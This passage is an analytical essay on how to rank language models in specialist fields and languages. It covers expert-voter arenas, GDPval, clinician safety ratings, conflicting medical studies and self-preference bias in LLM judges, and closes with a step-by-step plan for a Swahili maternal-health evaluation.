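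All of these boards depend on the language model that sorts the prompts. In the data that LMArena released in 2025, the share of prompts classified as instruction following fell sharply, mostly because LMArena had replaced its classifier, Llama 3 70B, with the stricter DeepSeek V3.

Two numbers determine how large a category looks. Recall is the share of qualifying prompts that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the prompts it tags that really qualify. Together they give

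share tagged = true share × recall / precision

In a hypothetical example, 20% of prompts truly qualify for a category. A lenient classifier with 90% recall and 60% precision tags 30% of all prompts, while a strict one with 70% recall and 90% precision tags about 16%. Switching from the lenient classifier to the strict one therefore shrinks the category by almost half, even though users ask the same things.

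A new classifier also changes which votes count towards a category's ranking, so a model can rise or fall even if neither it nor the voters have changed. A fair comparison between two dates requires using the same classifier for both.

LMArena chose DeepSeek V3 by comparing several candidates' labels with those of four larger language models. If at least two of the four put a prompt in a category, LMArena counted that category as correct. Precision in this test therefore measures agreement with other language models, not with people.

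Classifier errors matter most in a small category such as expert prompts. Suppose 3% of prompts are truly expert, and the classifier finds 90% of those but also wrongly tags 3% of the rest. It would tag 5.6% of all prompts, close to Arena's actual figure, and about half of those would not be expert. LMArena says it tested the expert classifier on a sample of Arena data but doesn't report an error rate. It acknowledges that its labels are noisier than human experts' would be.

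### Expert questions from people who aren't experts

Even a perfect classifier would only identify expert questions, not expert users. One of the expert prompts LMArena published is about how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem helps prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist or a student might ask this, but the student is less likely to notice a wrong step in the answer.

Scale, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, has better information about the voters on its comparison site, Showdown. Its contributors get free access to leading models through a chat app, which sometimes invites them to compare two answers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took each contributor's latest job title from their résumé and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professions.

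Most questions about a profession came from people outside it. Healthcare professionals asked 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals asked under 4% of the legal and policy ones. Professionals were overrepresented in questions about surgery and court documents, while other people asked more about fitness, skin conditions and visas. Scale's contributors aren't typical of Arena's visitors, but if the shares are even roughly similar, lawyers cast only a small part of the votes on Arena's legal board. This might also explain why GPT-4o scored highly in medicine but did less well on expert prompts.

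Filtering for difficulty could still leave mostly questions from non-specialists. Gu and colleagues classed 51% of legal professionals' questions about law as highly difficult. If 10% of everyone else's legal questions were equally difficult, legal professionals would have asked only about 16% of the difficult ones. They would have asked most of them only if fewer than 2% of everyone else's questions were that difficult.

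This matters only if professionals prefer different models. Gu and colleagues tested this on 108,176 Showdown prompts by comparing a regression that included profession with one that didn't. After they controlled for topic, the test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 expected by chance, so the result is very unlikely to be chance if the votes are independent. But contributors can vote many times, and a few prolific voters with unusual tastes could make a whole profession look different. With so many votes, even a very small difference would be statistically significant, so the statistic doesn't show how large the effect is.

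In the clearest example, a set of 32,535 comparisons about coding, all four Claude 4.5 models scored higher with software engineers than with everyone else. Claude 4.5 models also gained on Arena's expert prompts, so filtering by prompt may capture some of what real experts prefer, at least in coding. But the engineers may also have asked harder coding questions, so their preferences aren't the only possible explanation.

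### SciArena: recruiting the researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules difficult to characterize for use in treatments. The site finds 30 relevant passages from papers and gives them to two models, which write answers with citations. Another model then removes formatting such as bold text. Because both models get the same passages, the comparison tests how well they use papers rather than how well they find them.

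In the first phase, 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, or the humanities and social sciences voted. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. Anyone can now use the site, and the ranking includes visitors' votes that pass a check for suspicious behaviour.

The paper reports 20,832 votes but doesn't clearly separate the first phase from the rest. That total probably includes votes from visitors as well as the original 102 participants, because the battle counts on the January 2026 leaderboard add up to almost the same number and include models released late in 2025.

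Zhao and colleagues checked the votes from the first phase by having a second expert with a similar background judge 400 of the comparisons. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. The weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, averaged 0.76. Researchers who judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

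The check on visitors' votes was weaker. Three authors reviewed 150 votes and couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the subject. They called 74% of the remaining votes clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. The reviewers knew how each visitor had voted, so this was an easier test to pass than an independent second vote.

The voters' treatment of citations is better evidence that expertise makes a difference. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances almost as much as supporting ones. On SciArena, the coefficient was +0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones, as would happen if researchers checked whether a paper supports a claim. Length also mattered less on SciArena, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena. The two sites differ in their questions and presentation as well as their voters, so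 expertise may not explain the whole difference.

Expert votes are scarce, however, and SciArena divides them among many models. OpenAI's o3 led the January 2026 ranking with 1,151 points, 25 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which had only 341 battles. The gaps within disciplines are even less certain. Gemini 3 Pro led in healthcare by 9 points but had 215 battles in total, or about 54 per discipline if spread evenly. On Arena's French board, 377 votes gave a margin of error of ±33 points, which implies about ±87 for 54 votes. SciArena therefore can't show which of the leading models is best for healthcare research, let alone for cardiology.

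### Research proposals and data analyses

Longer and more creative work makes expert judgement harder. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models and 5 research agents. Each agent ran on two base models, which gave 24 systems in all. For each task, the systems received the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a real computer science paper and had to propose a new method. The 105 participating researchers cast over 6,000 votes on proposals in areas where they said they had expertise.

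Their agreement on overall quality was only 56.8% on the 3,888 comparisons with at least two votes. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha can't be higher than raw agreement if both count only exact matches, so this alpha must give more credit for near misses or ties.

The ranking was still stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly recalculated it with half of the researchers, it correlated with the original at 0.98 on average. As in Pariksha, many disagreements about single comparisons averaged out. GPT-5.1 came first. An agent called AI-Researcher raised DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, while the other four agents made it do worse.

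The votes may partly reward how thoroughly a proposal is written up. High-ranking proposals contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while low-ranking ones often resembled abstracts. Adjusting for length changed the ranking noticeably, and correlations with the original ranking were between 0.75 and 0.88. Researchers also couldn't look anything up, so they had to rely on memory and the abstracts provided to judge whether an idea was new.

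Small pilots in biology and physics ranked four of the systems in the same order as in computer science. Each pilot had only four experts, who each made about 50 comparisons, and the four systems were mostly far apart in the main ranking. The results are promising, but they don't show that closely matched systems would keep their order in another science.

DSArena selects voters who need a data analysis, whatever their expertise. Users upload their own data and a question about it, and two models each produce a full analysis, with a report that averages 13 pages. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) reports 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. When users gave reasons for their vote, the most common were that the report was more complete (61%), was more accurate (48%) or had better charts (32%).

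Users know what they wanted to find out, but they may not be able to check the statistics. Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges evaluate 500 of the comparisons. In 37, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users picked it in 41%. In one comparison of reports on survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while the judges preferred the one that handled incomplete follow-up properly and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

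The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. A panel of statisticians could check whether the judges were right. If they were, a model could move up this ranking by adding charts to a flawed analysis.

### GDPval: tasks from real work

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, which tests models on the products of office work instead of chat answers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, journalists and hotel concierges.

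Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote GDPval's tasks based on work they had done. They first had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a guide to managing reservations. The average task would take a professional about seven hours.

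GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect, because some models have a recognizable style and Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Each model attempts each task three times and three graders judge each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes about a year of one person's full-time work.

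Comparing models with a person can show whether all the models are bad, which Arena's scores can't. If every model wrote poor legal briefs, they would all lose to the lawyer.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where its work was rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' update to *GDPval* (2026) puts the best model at about 74%. AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* gives 83% for GPT-5.4, and LLM Benchmark Watch's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI didn't report a score for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

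Including ties makes the models' scores higher than a plain win rate would. If a tenth of comparisons were ties and the model and the professional won equally often, the combined score would be 55%, not 50%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore shows wins alone by default, with the combined score as an option.

A win rate also treats a slightly weaker memo and a dangerous mistake as equal losses. In the original study, Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review the tasks that GPT-5 lost. In about 3% of ratings, they judged its work catastrophic, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, and in roughly another 26% they judged it unfit for use. In 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

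The ranking also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files but 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Different occupations use different files, so part of this variation may reflect the kind of work. Even so, the overall score is a poor basis for choosing a model if an organization mostly produces plain text.

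GDPval's tasks are also clearer than much real work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

This may help explain why a score of 85% on GDPval doesn't mean that models can replace the people who wrote its tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which are newer than GPT-5.5.

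GDPval chooses its occupations based on the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to pick fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark instead covers areas where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but it is less useful for an estate agent or a social worker, whose fields GDPval includes and theirs leaves out. Neither approach gives much reason to include work that is common in India but rare in the United States.

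LMArena compared its expert board with GDPval and found the two largely consistent. Five models appear in both, but LMArena didn't know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 OpenAI had tested. With the thinking version, only one of the ten model pairs changes order, and Kendall's tau is 0.8. With the ordinary version, three pairs change order and tau is 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the ordinary Opus also scored within 5 points of each other, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether filtered votes can replace professional graders.

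### How well could a judge match the experts?

Expert time is expensive, so all of these projects except Arena Expert and Showdown also tested automatic judges. The judges' accuracy, which looks low, should be compared with how often experts agree with each other.

Suppose 90% of experts would prefer the same answer in every comparison. Two experts then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect judge, which always picks the majority's favourite, matches a single expert 90% of the time. More generally, if two experts agree at a rate a on choices without ties, no judge can match individual votes more often than

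ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Evaluation | Agreement between experts | Rough ceiling for a judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 82% | 90% | 65.1% |
| GDPval | 71% | 82% | 66% |
| Ideation Arena | 56.8% | 68% | 72.6% |

On SciArena, the best judge, o3, is 25 points below the ceiling, so it misses a lot that researchers agree on. The gap may be somewhat smaller in practice, because visitors' votes are probably noisier than those of the trained researchers. OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval and gave it a scoring guide for each task. This grader comes within 5 points of the rate at which two professionals agree, but is 16 points below the ceiling.

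Judges' accuracy on Ideation Arena ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A score above the ceiling would be impossible if both figures used the same measure, so they must have been calculated with different rules for ties or from different votes. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that judges can't yet reproduce expert preferences reliably, but with this much disagreement among researchers, even an excellent judge would get a low score.

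DSArena has no comparable ceiling because only the user who brought each task voted on it. Its three judges agreed with users 66% to 67% of the time. Their rankings of the models also differed from the users' ranking, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.64, so averaging over many comparisons didn't remove the disagreement.

### What each method can claim about a field

In law, for example, Arena's Legal and Government board can show which models people with legal questions prefer, and it collects votes continuously at little extra cost. The board suits a company building a legal helpline for the public, but a law firm would learn less from it because most of the voters are probably not lawyers. The expert board doesn't solve this problem, since it mixes law with every other field.

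Recruiting lawyers to vote, as SciArena recruited its voters, would support a claim about what lawyers prefer, as long as the organizers checked the lawyers' qualifications and collected enough votes for each area of law. Each area needs its own votes because a tax lawyer may be no better than an educated amateur at judging an answer about asylum.

Of these evaluations, only GDPval can support the claim that a model's legal work is as good as a lawyer's, because lawyers write the tasks and compare the results. But the published scores for law come from five tasks, so a single task can change a model's law score by up to 20 points. The overall result is much better evidence about digital office work in general than about any one occupation.

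Even a large panel of lawyers would only tell us which contract they preferred, not whether it would hold up in court. Ideation Arena has the same limitation because nobody carried out the research proposals to see which ones worked.

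## Medicine: what clinicians' votes show and what they miss

A doctor can prefer an answer that would harm a patient, and researchers have asked clinicians about both preference and safety to measure how far the two diverge. Physicians' ratings can also conflict between studies. In one 2026 study they favored general chatbots over a specialized medical tool, and a second study that year found the reverse.

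### MedArena and the questions clinicians ask

MedArena, an arena for clinicians only, opened in March 2025. US clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network that checks its members' US licences, or enter their US provider number, which the site verifies. Clinicians in other countries must supply credentials such as a national ID, but Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MedArena* that nobody checks these credentials.

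As on Arena, clinicians type their own questions and vote on the answers, but they can also explain their choice. The site asks them to leave out identifiable patient information, so it can't test models on complete medical records. It also has no specialized medical chatbots, because products such as OpenEvidence couldn't be connected to it.

By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had given 1,571 preferences on 12 models. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, had reported over 1,200 preferences in late April, so the site gained fewer than 400 in the next six months.

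About a third of the questions asked for medical facts, which is what exam-style benchmarks mostly test. Another third concerned treatments and guidelines, and about a fifth described a case. The rest included requests for patient explanations and for help with paperwork, such as an appeal to an insurer that had refused to pay for a heart failure drug. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models before voting.

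Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of the reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Clinicians may still value accuracy at least as much as detail, because when both answers seem correct, they have to choose on other grounds. But voters can only penalize mistakes they notice, and half of the votes took less than a minute.

The table shows part of the ranking as of 1 November 2025. It is now a historical record because all of these models have successors.

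| Model | Score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | −35 to +45 |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | −29 to +35 |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1021 | −38 to +43 |
| o3-mini | 992 | −37 to +48 |
| o1 | 981 | −47 to +52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | −53 to +56 |

The leader's 25-point advantage over GPT-4o corresponds to a win rate of about 54% and could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Pro second overall but leave it out of this table, apparently because it had too few votes. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dropped to third. Bold text improved an answer's chances of winning, as on compar:IA, while lists slightly reduced them.

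There are far too few votes to rank models within a specialty. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking won 20 of its 27 comparisons on cardiology questions, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. In neurology, the model with the best record won 8 of its 13 comparisons. SciArena has the same problem in healthcare, and checking voters' credentials doesn't solve it.

### Measuring safety separately

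MOOVE, a platform from the Swiss university EPFL, asks clinicians to choose the better of two anonymous answers and to score each one from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means that the answer has notable problems and could mislead, and −2 means that it is dangerous or seriously misleading. MOOVE uses the preferences to produce a Bradley–Terry ranking and the scores to measure how often each model fails, counting a score of −1 or −2 as a failure.

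Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, analysed 18,685 preference judgements from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They found that models clinicians often preferred could still fail on harmlessness and accuracy at substantial rates, which varied by specialty. Their longer paper from August 2026, *Preferred, Not Safer*, extends the data to 26,804 judgements. The next table shows six of its models.

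| Model | Preference score | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The first two models are almost tied on preference. If the scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. But GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often. Across the 12 models with published rates, the Spearman correlation between preference rank and harmlessness failures works out at about 0.06, so the ranking says almost nothing about how often a model gives harmful answers. (The correlation of −0.64 printed in the paper doesn't fit the rates in its table.)

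The failure rates don't rank the models' safety fairly either, because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Some models also had to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. GPT-4o failed on 53% of its ECG ratings, which probably explains much of its poor accuracy.

A comparison within each vote avoids this problem. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues had a full set of scores from the clinician who voted.

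| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more harmful or less accurate. When the two answers differed on harmlessness, they preferred the safer one 93% of the time. The paper's figure of 46% for votes that carry no positive signal about harmlessness combines the last two columns, but most of those votes are ties, and two equally safe answers are not a concern. However, the same person gave both the vote and the scores, so some clinicians may have adjusted their scores to match their choice.

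A better explanation for the gap is that votes only compare two answers, so they can't reveal a weakness that both share. If two answers score −1 and −2, the first still wins, so a model can win many votes with answers that nobody should follow.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking, which reverses a vote when the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. By the figures above, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes, and it does nothing when both answers are unsafe. Their other recommendation, to publish failure rates alongside preferences, is more useful.

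They also argue that presentation influences clinicians slightly more than safety does. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.588 versus 0.551). But in medicine completeness is also a matter of safety, because an answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is unsafe.

### Why failure rates differ between specialties

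The differences between specialties are very large. The paper calls an answer "dangerous" if it fails on either harmlessness or accuracy.

| Specialty | Either failure | Failures on harmlessness | Failures on accuracy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology ECG | 89.9% | 24.4% | 86.9% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 31.2% | 36.2% | 1,360 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2,084 |
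| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |

Clinicians marked only about a quarter of those ECG answers as harmful, so "dangerous" is too strong a word for the result. The high rate also reflects the difficulty of reading an image, and a model that misreads ECGs may still answer written questions about heart disease well. The median prompt was 15 words long in endocrinology and 92 in critical care, and across the platform, accuracy failures rose from 24% on shorter prompts to 39% on longer ones. A hospital department can't tell from these figures how risky a model would be on its own questions, but it can see that an average over all specialties would be a poor guide.

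Safety scores also need more than one rater. *MeditronFO* (2026), which used clinicians' judgements from the same platform, reports a kappa of 0.306 between clinicians when they chose the safer of two answers. An LLM judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.311. The judge's kappa on the other criteria, such as clarity, was between 0.574 and 0.606. A judge can therefore agree with clinicians on safety as well as they agree with each other and still often disagree with them, and a model's failure rate could depend heavily on who rated it.

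### Two studies with opposite results

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. General models beat it in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse.

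| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 100, from clinicians using a GPT chatbot at the hospital system NYU Langone | 620, from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 US physicians | 149 US physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Scores from 1 to 4 for each answer | Comparisons of two answers |
| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness |
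| Blinding | System names hidden, original formatting kept | System names hidden, identical layout |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Authors | Researchers at NYU Langone | Researchers at several US universities, with OpenEvidence running the survey |

In the *Nature Medicine* study, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62 out of 4. The medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI scored 3.24 and 3.17, lower than the 3.27 for Google's automatic search summaries. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general models above the medical tools. The study found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful advice, though 100 queries are too few to rule out a modest one.

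The point-of-care study's main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four criteria.

Both studies have serious critics. The *Nature Medicine* study originally relied on two public benchmarks. OpenAI created one of them, HealthBench, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. A reviewer objected that this favoured OpenAI's own model, and the team added the 100 queries and the physicians in response. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the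 rules required. UpToDate criticized the small sample, which outsiders can't reproduce because the team released only some of the queries.

The main concern about the point-of-care study is OpenEvidence's role. None of the authors works there, and the statistician didn't know which system was which during the analysis. But the company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid them. It contacted 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. We can't tell whether physicians who disliked the company were less likely to take part.

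### What could explain the difference

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each study found a consistent pattern across its raters. The source of the questions is a more likely one, because each study took its queries from users of the kind of system that won. Doctors may ask OpenEvidence for a drug dose and a general chatbot for help with a complicated case, as one physician told Spichak he does. Feng and colleagues also left out follow-up questions and tasks such as documentation and summarizing, which may suit general models better.

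Both teams used questions from HealthBench, which allows a partial test of whether the source of the questions explains the reversal. In the point-of-care study, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from +25 to +14 on these questions, but it still came first. In the *Nature Medicine* study, GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score. The source may therefore affect the size of the gap, but it probably doesn't account for the whole reversal. The comparison is imperfect because the teams used different samples of HealthBench, and only Feng and colleagues had physicians judge the answers.

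The result can't be due to newer general models either, because the point-of-care study used the newer versions of GPT and Claude and the same Gemini 3.1 Pro. But OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies. Vishwanath and colleagues last used it in February 2026 and copied answers from its website. Feng and colleagues used the June version through a direct software connection, which avoids formatting errors and cut-off text.

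Presentation probably explains part of the gap. Physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study gave OpenEvidence its lowest score, 2.84, for clarity, which the point-of-care study didn't measure. But if the overall score is a simple average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence would have needed 3.96 for clarity to match Claude. In their notes, raters also complained about missing safety information more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system.

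Raters in the point-of-care study instead judged sources and ease of verification, which should favor a tool that specializes in medical literature. Yet two-thirds of them saw no citations, so they had to judge sources from the text alone. These criteria don't explain OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy. Answer length doesn't either, because OpenEvidence still scored +17 on accuracy when its answer was shorter. Length may explain why GPT-5.5 did so badly, because its answers were shorter in 83% of comparisons.

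Familiarity with OpenEvidence seems to matter too. The company's lead on accuracy was +34 among physicians with an account and +23 among those without one. Familiarity could explain some of that lead, but OpenEvidence would have come first even without its own users' votes.

That leaves the raters' specialties, the version of OpenEvidence and the way each team collected its answers, which we can't separate with the published data. The clearest test would have both groups of physicians judge answers to both sets of questions, with the same version of each system answering both sets. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so another team could do half of this now. Until someone does, a hospital can't conclude from either study that specialized tools are better or worse in general.

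### Automatic judges compared with physicians

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same answer pairs as the physicians who saw no citations. They compared each model's ranking of the systems with the physicians' ranking using Kendall's tau, averaged over the five criteria. The table also expresses each tau as the average number of system pairs, out of six, that the model and the physicians ordered the same way.

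| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than chance, since a random order would match the physicians on three pairs on average. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although physicians ranked it last. Combining the judges didn't help.

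Feng and colleagues say that the judges generally agreed with physicians about the best system, but they can't have agreed on every criterion. Physicians always ranked OpenEvidence first. A judge that did the same would agree with them on at least three of the six pairs, so a negative tau means that the judge ranked another system first. Tau can also exaggerate small disagreements. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, yet reversing the two would lower a judge's tau by a third of a point.

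### Judges that favour their own answers

GPT-5.5's high opinion of itself isn't unusual. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer the same 620 questions, and then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. A model may put its own answer first because it really is the best, so the team compared its ranking with those of the other seven judges:

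bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average rank of its answers | Bias towards its own answers | Rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
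| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.4 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.9 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually did too. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself at or near the top far more often than the other judges did.

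The bias persisted even though the judges couldn't see the names, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or a familiar idea of what makes a good answer.

Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their comparison with physicians, so a model could be right about its own answer and the other judges wrong. But the eight models can't all be right. The average place in any ranking of eight answers is 4.5, and a bias of 1.22 means that the models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. They therefore overrated their own answers by an average of about one place, whatever the correct order was.

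Developers can reduce the problem by excluding a judge's verdicts on answers from its own company's models. Using several judges is not enough if they are also the models under test. On HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, although all three were being compared with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which had no judge on the panel. The vote could overrule one model that favoured its own answers, but it could not correct for a preference that all three shared. The 12 physicians' scores don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence in that study.

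## A step-by-step method for adding a language or a specialist field

A team ranking models for a new language or field can avoid many of the earlier studies' problems by planning for them before collecting votes. The ten steps below use an invented example in which a charity in Tanzania wants to choose one of eight models to answer questions in Swahili about pregnancy, birth and newborn babies. Swahili has much less text online than English, and bad advice about a newborn can do serious harm, so the charity needs both native speakers and midwives.

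Two reviews from 2025 support much of this method. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Google and Cohere, applies lessons from machine translation, a field that has struggled with multilingual evaluation for decades. It recommends using prompts originally written in the target language, testing whether differences could be due to chance, and reporting results separately for each language and task. It also advises researchers to read the answers as well as the scores, and to publish everything others need to repeat the work.

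The other review, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes mainly from Alibaba and covers 2,024 papers published between 2021 and 2024. Health made up only 4.5% of the benchmarks and law 3.8%, so the charity is unlikely to find much it can reuse.

A team looking for multilingual chat benchmarks should expect to find mostly translations. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most multilingual tests of generated text were translated from English. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that 61% of their benchmarks were not translations, but two-thirds of the papers in their review cover tasks such as classification, where a model picks a label instead of writing an answer.

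### 1. Decide whom the ranking is for

The charity first asks which of these eight models should answer Swahili questions from women in mainland Tanzania who are pregnant or have a baby under a year old. This question settles several later choices, such as excluding Kenyan Swahili speakers and letting midwives judge safety but not vote on which answer mothers prefer. Arena never defined its target group this precisely, so critics could compare the languages of its prompts with those of all internet users.

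The charity also decides in advance what would change its choice. It cares about a model that wins 60% of comparisons, but not 52%. It will reject any model if midwives mark more than 2% of its answers as dangerous, however popular the model is. Choosing these limits after seeing the results would make it too easy to favour a model the charity already liked.

### 2. Collect local prompts and a small anchor set

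The charity collects 600 questions from women at clinics and from an existing telephone helpline, with their consent and without personal details. It sets quotas so that the questions that are easiest to collect don't dominate: 240 about pregnancy, 90 about birth, 180 about newborns and 90 about the mother's health afterwards. Half come from rural districts. A quarter mix Swahili with English, because many women will write that way. Indic LLM-Arena also allows mixed-language questions.

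One mother asks, "Mtoto wangu ana siku tatu na macho yake ni ya njano. Nifanye nini?" ("My baby is three days old and has yellow eyes. What should I do?"). Another might mix in English and write "Baby ana siku tatu, macho ni yellow". A test with only the first version wouldn't show whether a model understands the second.

The charity also prepares an anchor set of 100 prompts, each with two fixed answers, in both English and Swahili. Like the comparison of native and shared items for MM-Eval, this set helps to distinguish a weakness in Swahili from the effect of harder questions. The charity will mainly use it to test automatic judges, and could translate it again if it adds another language.

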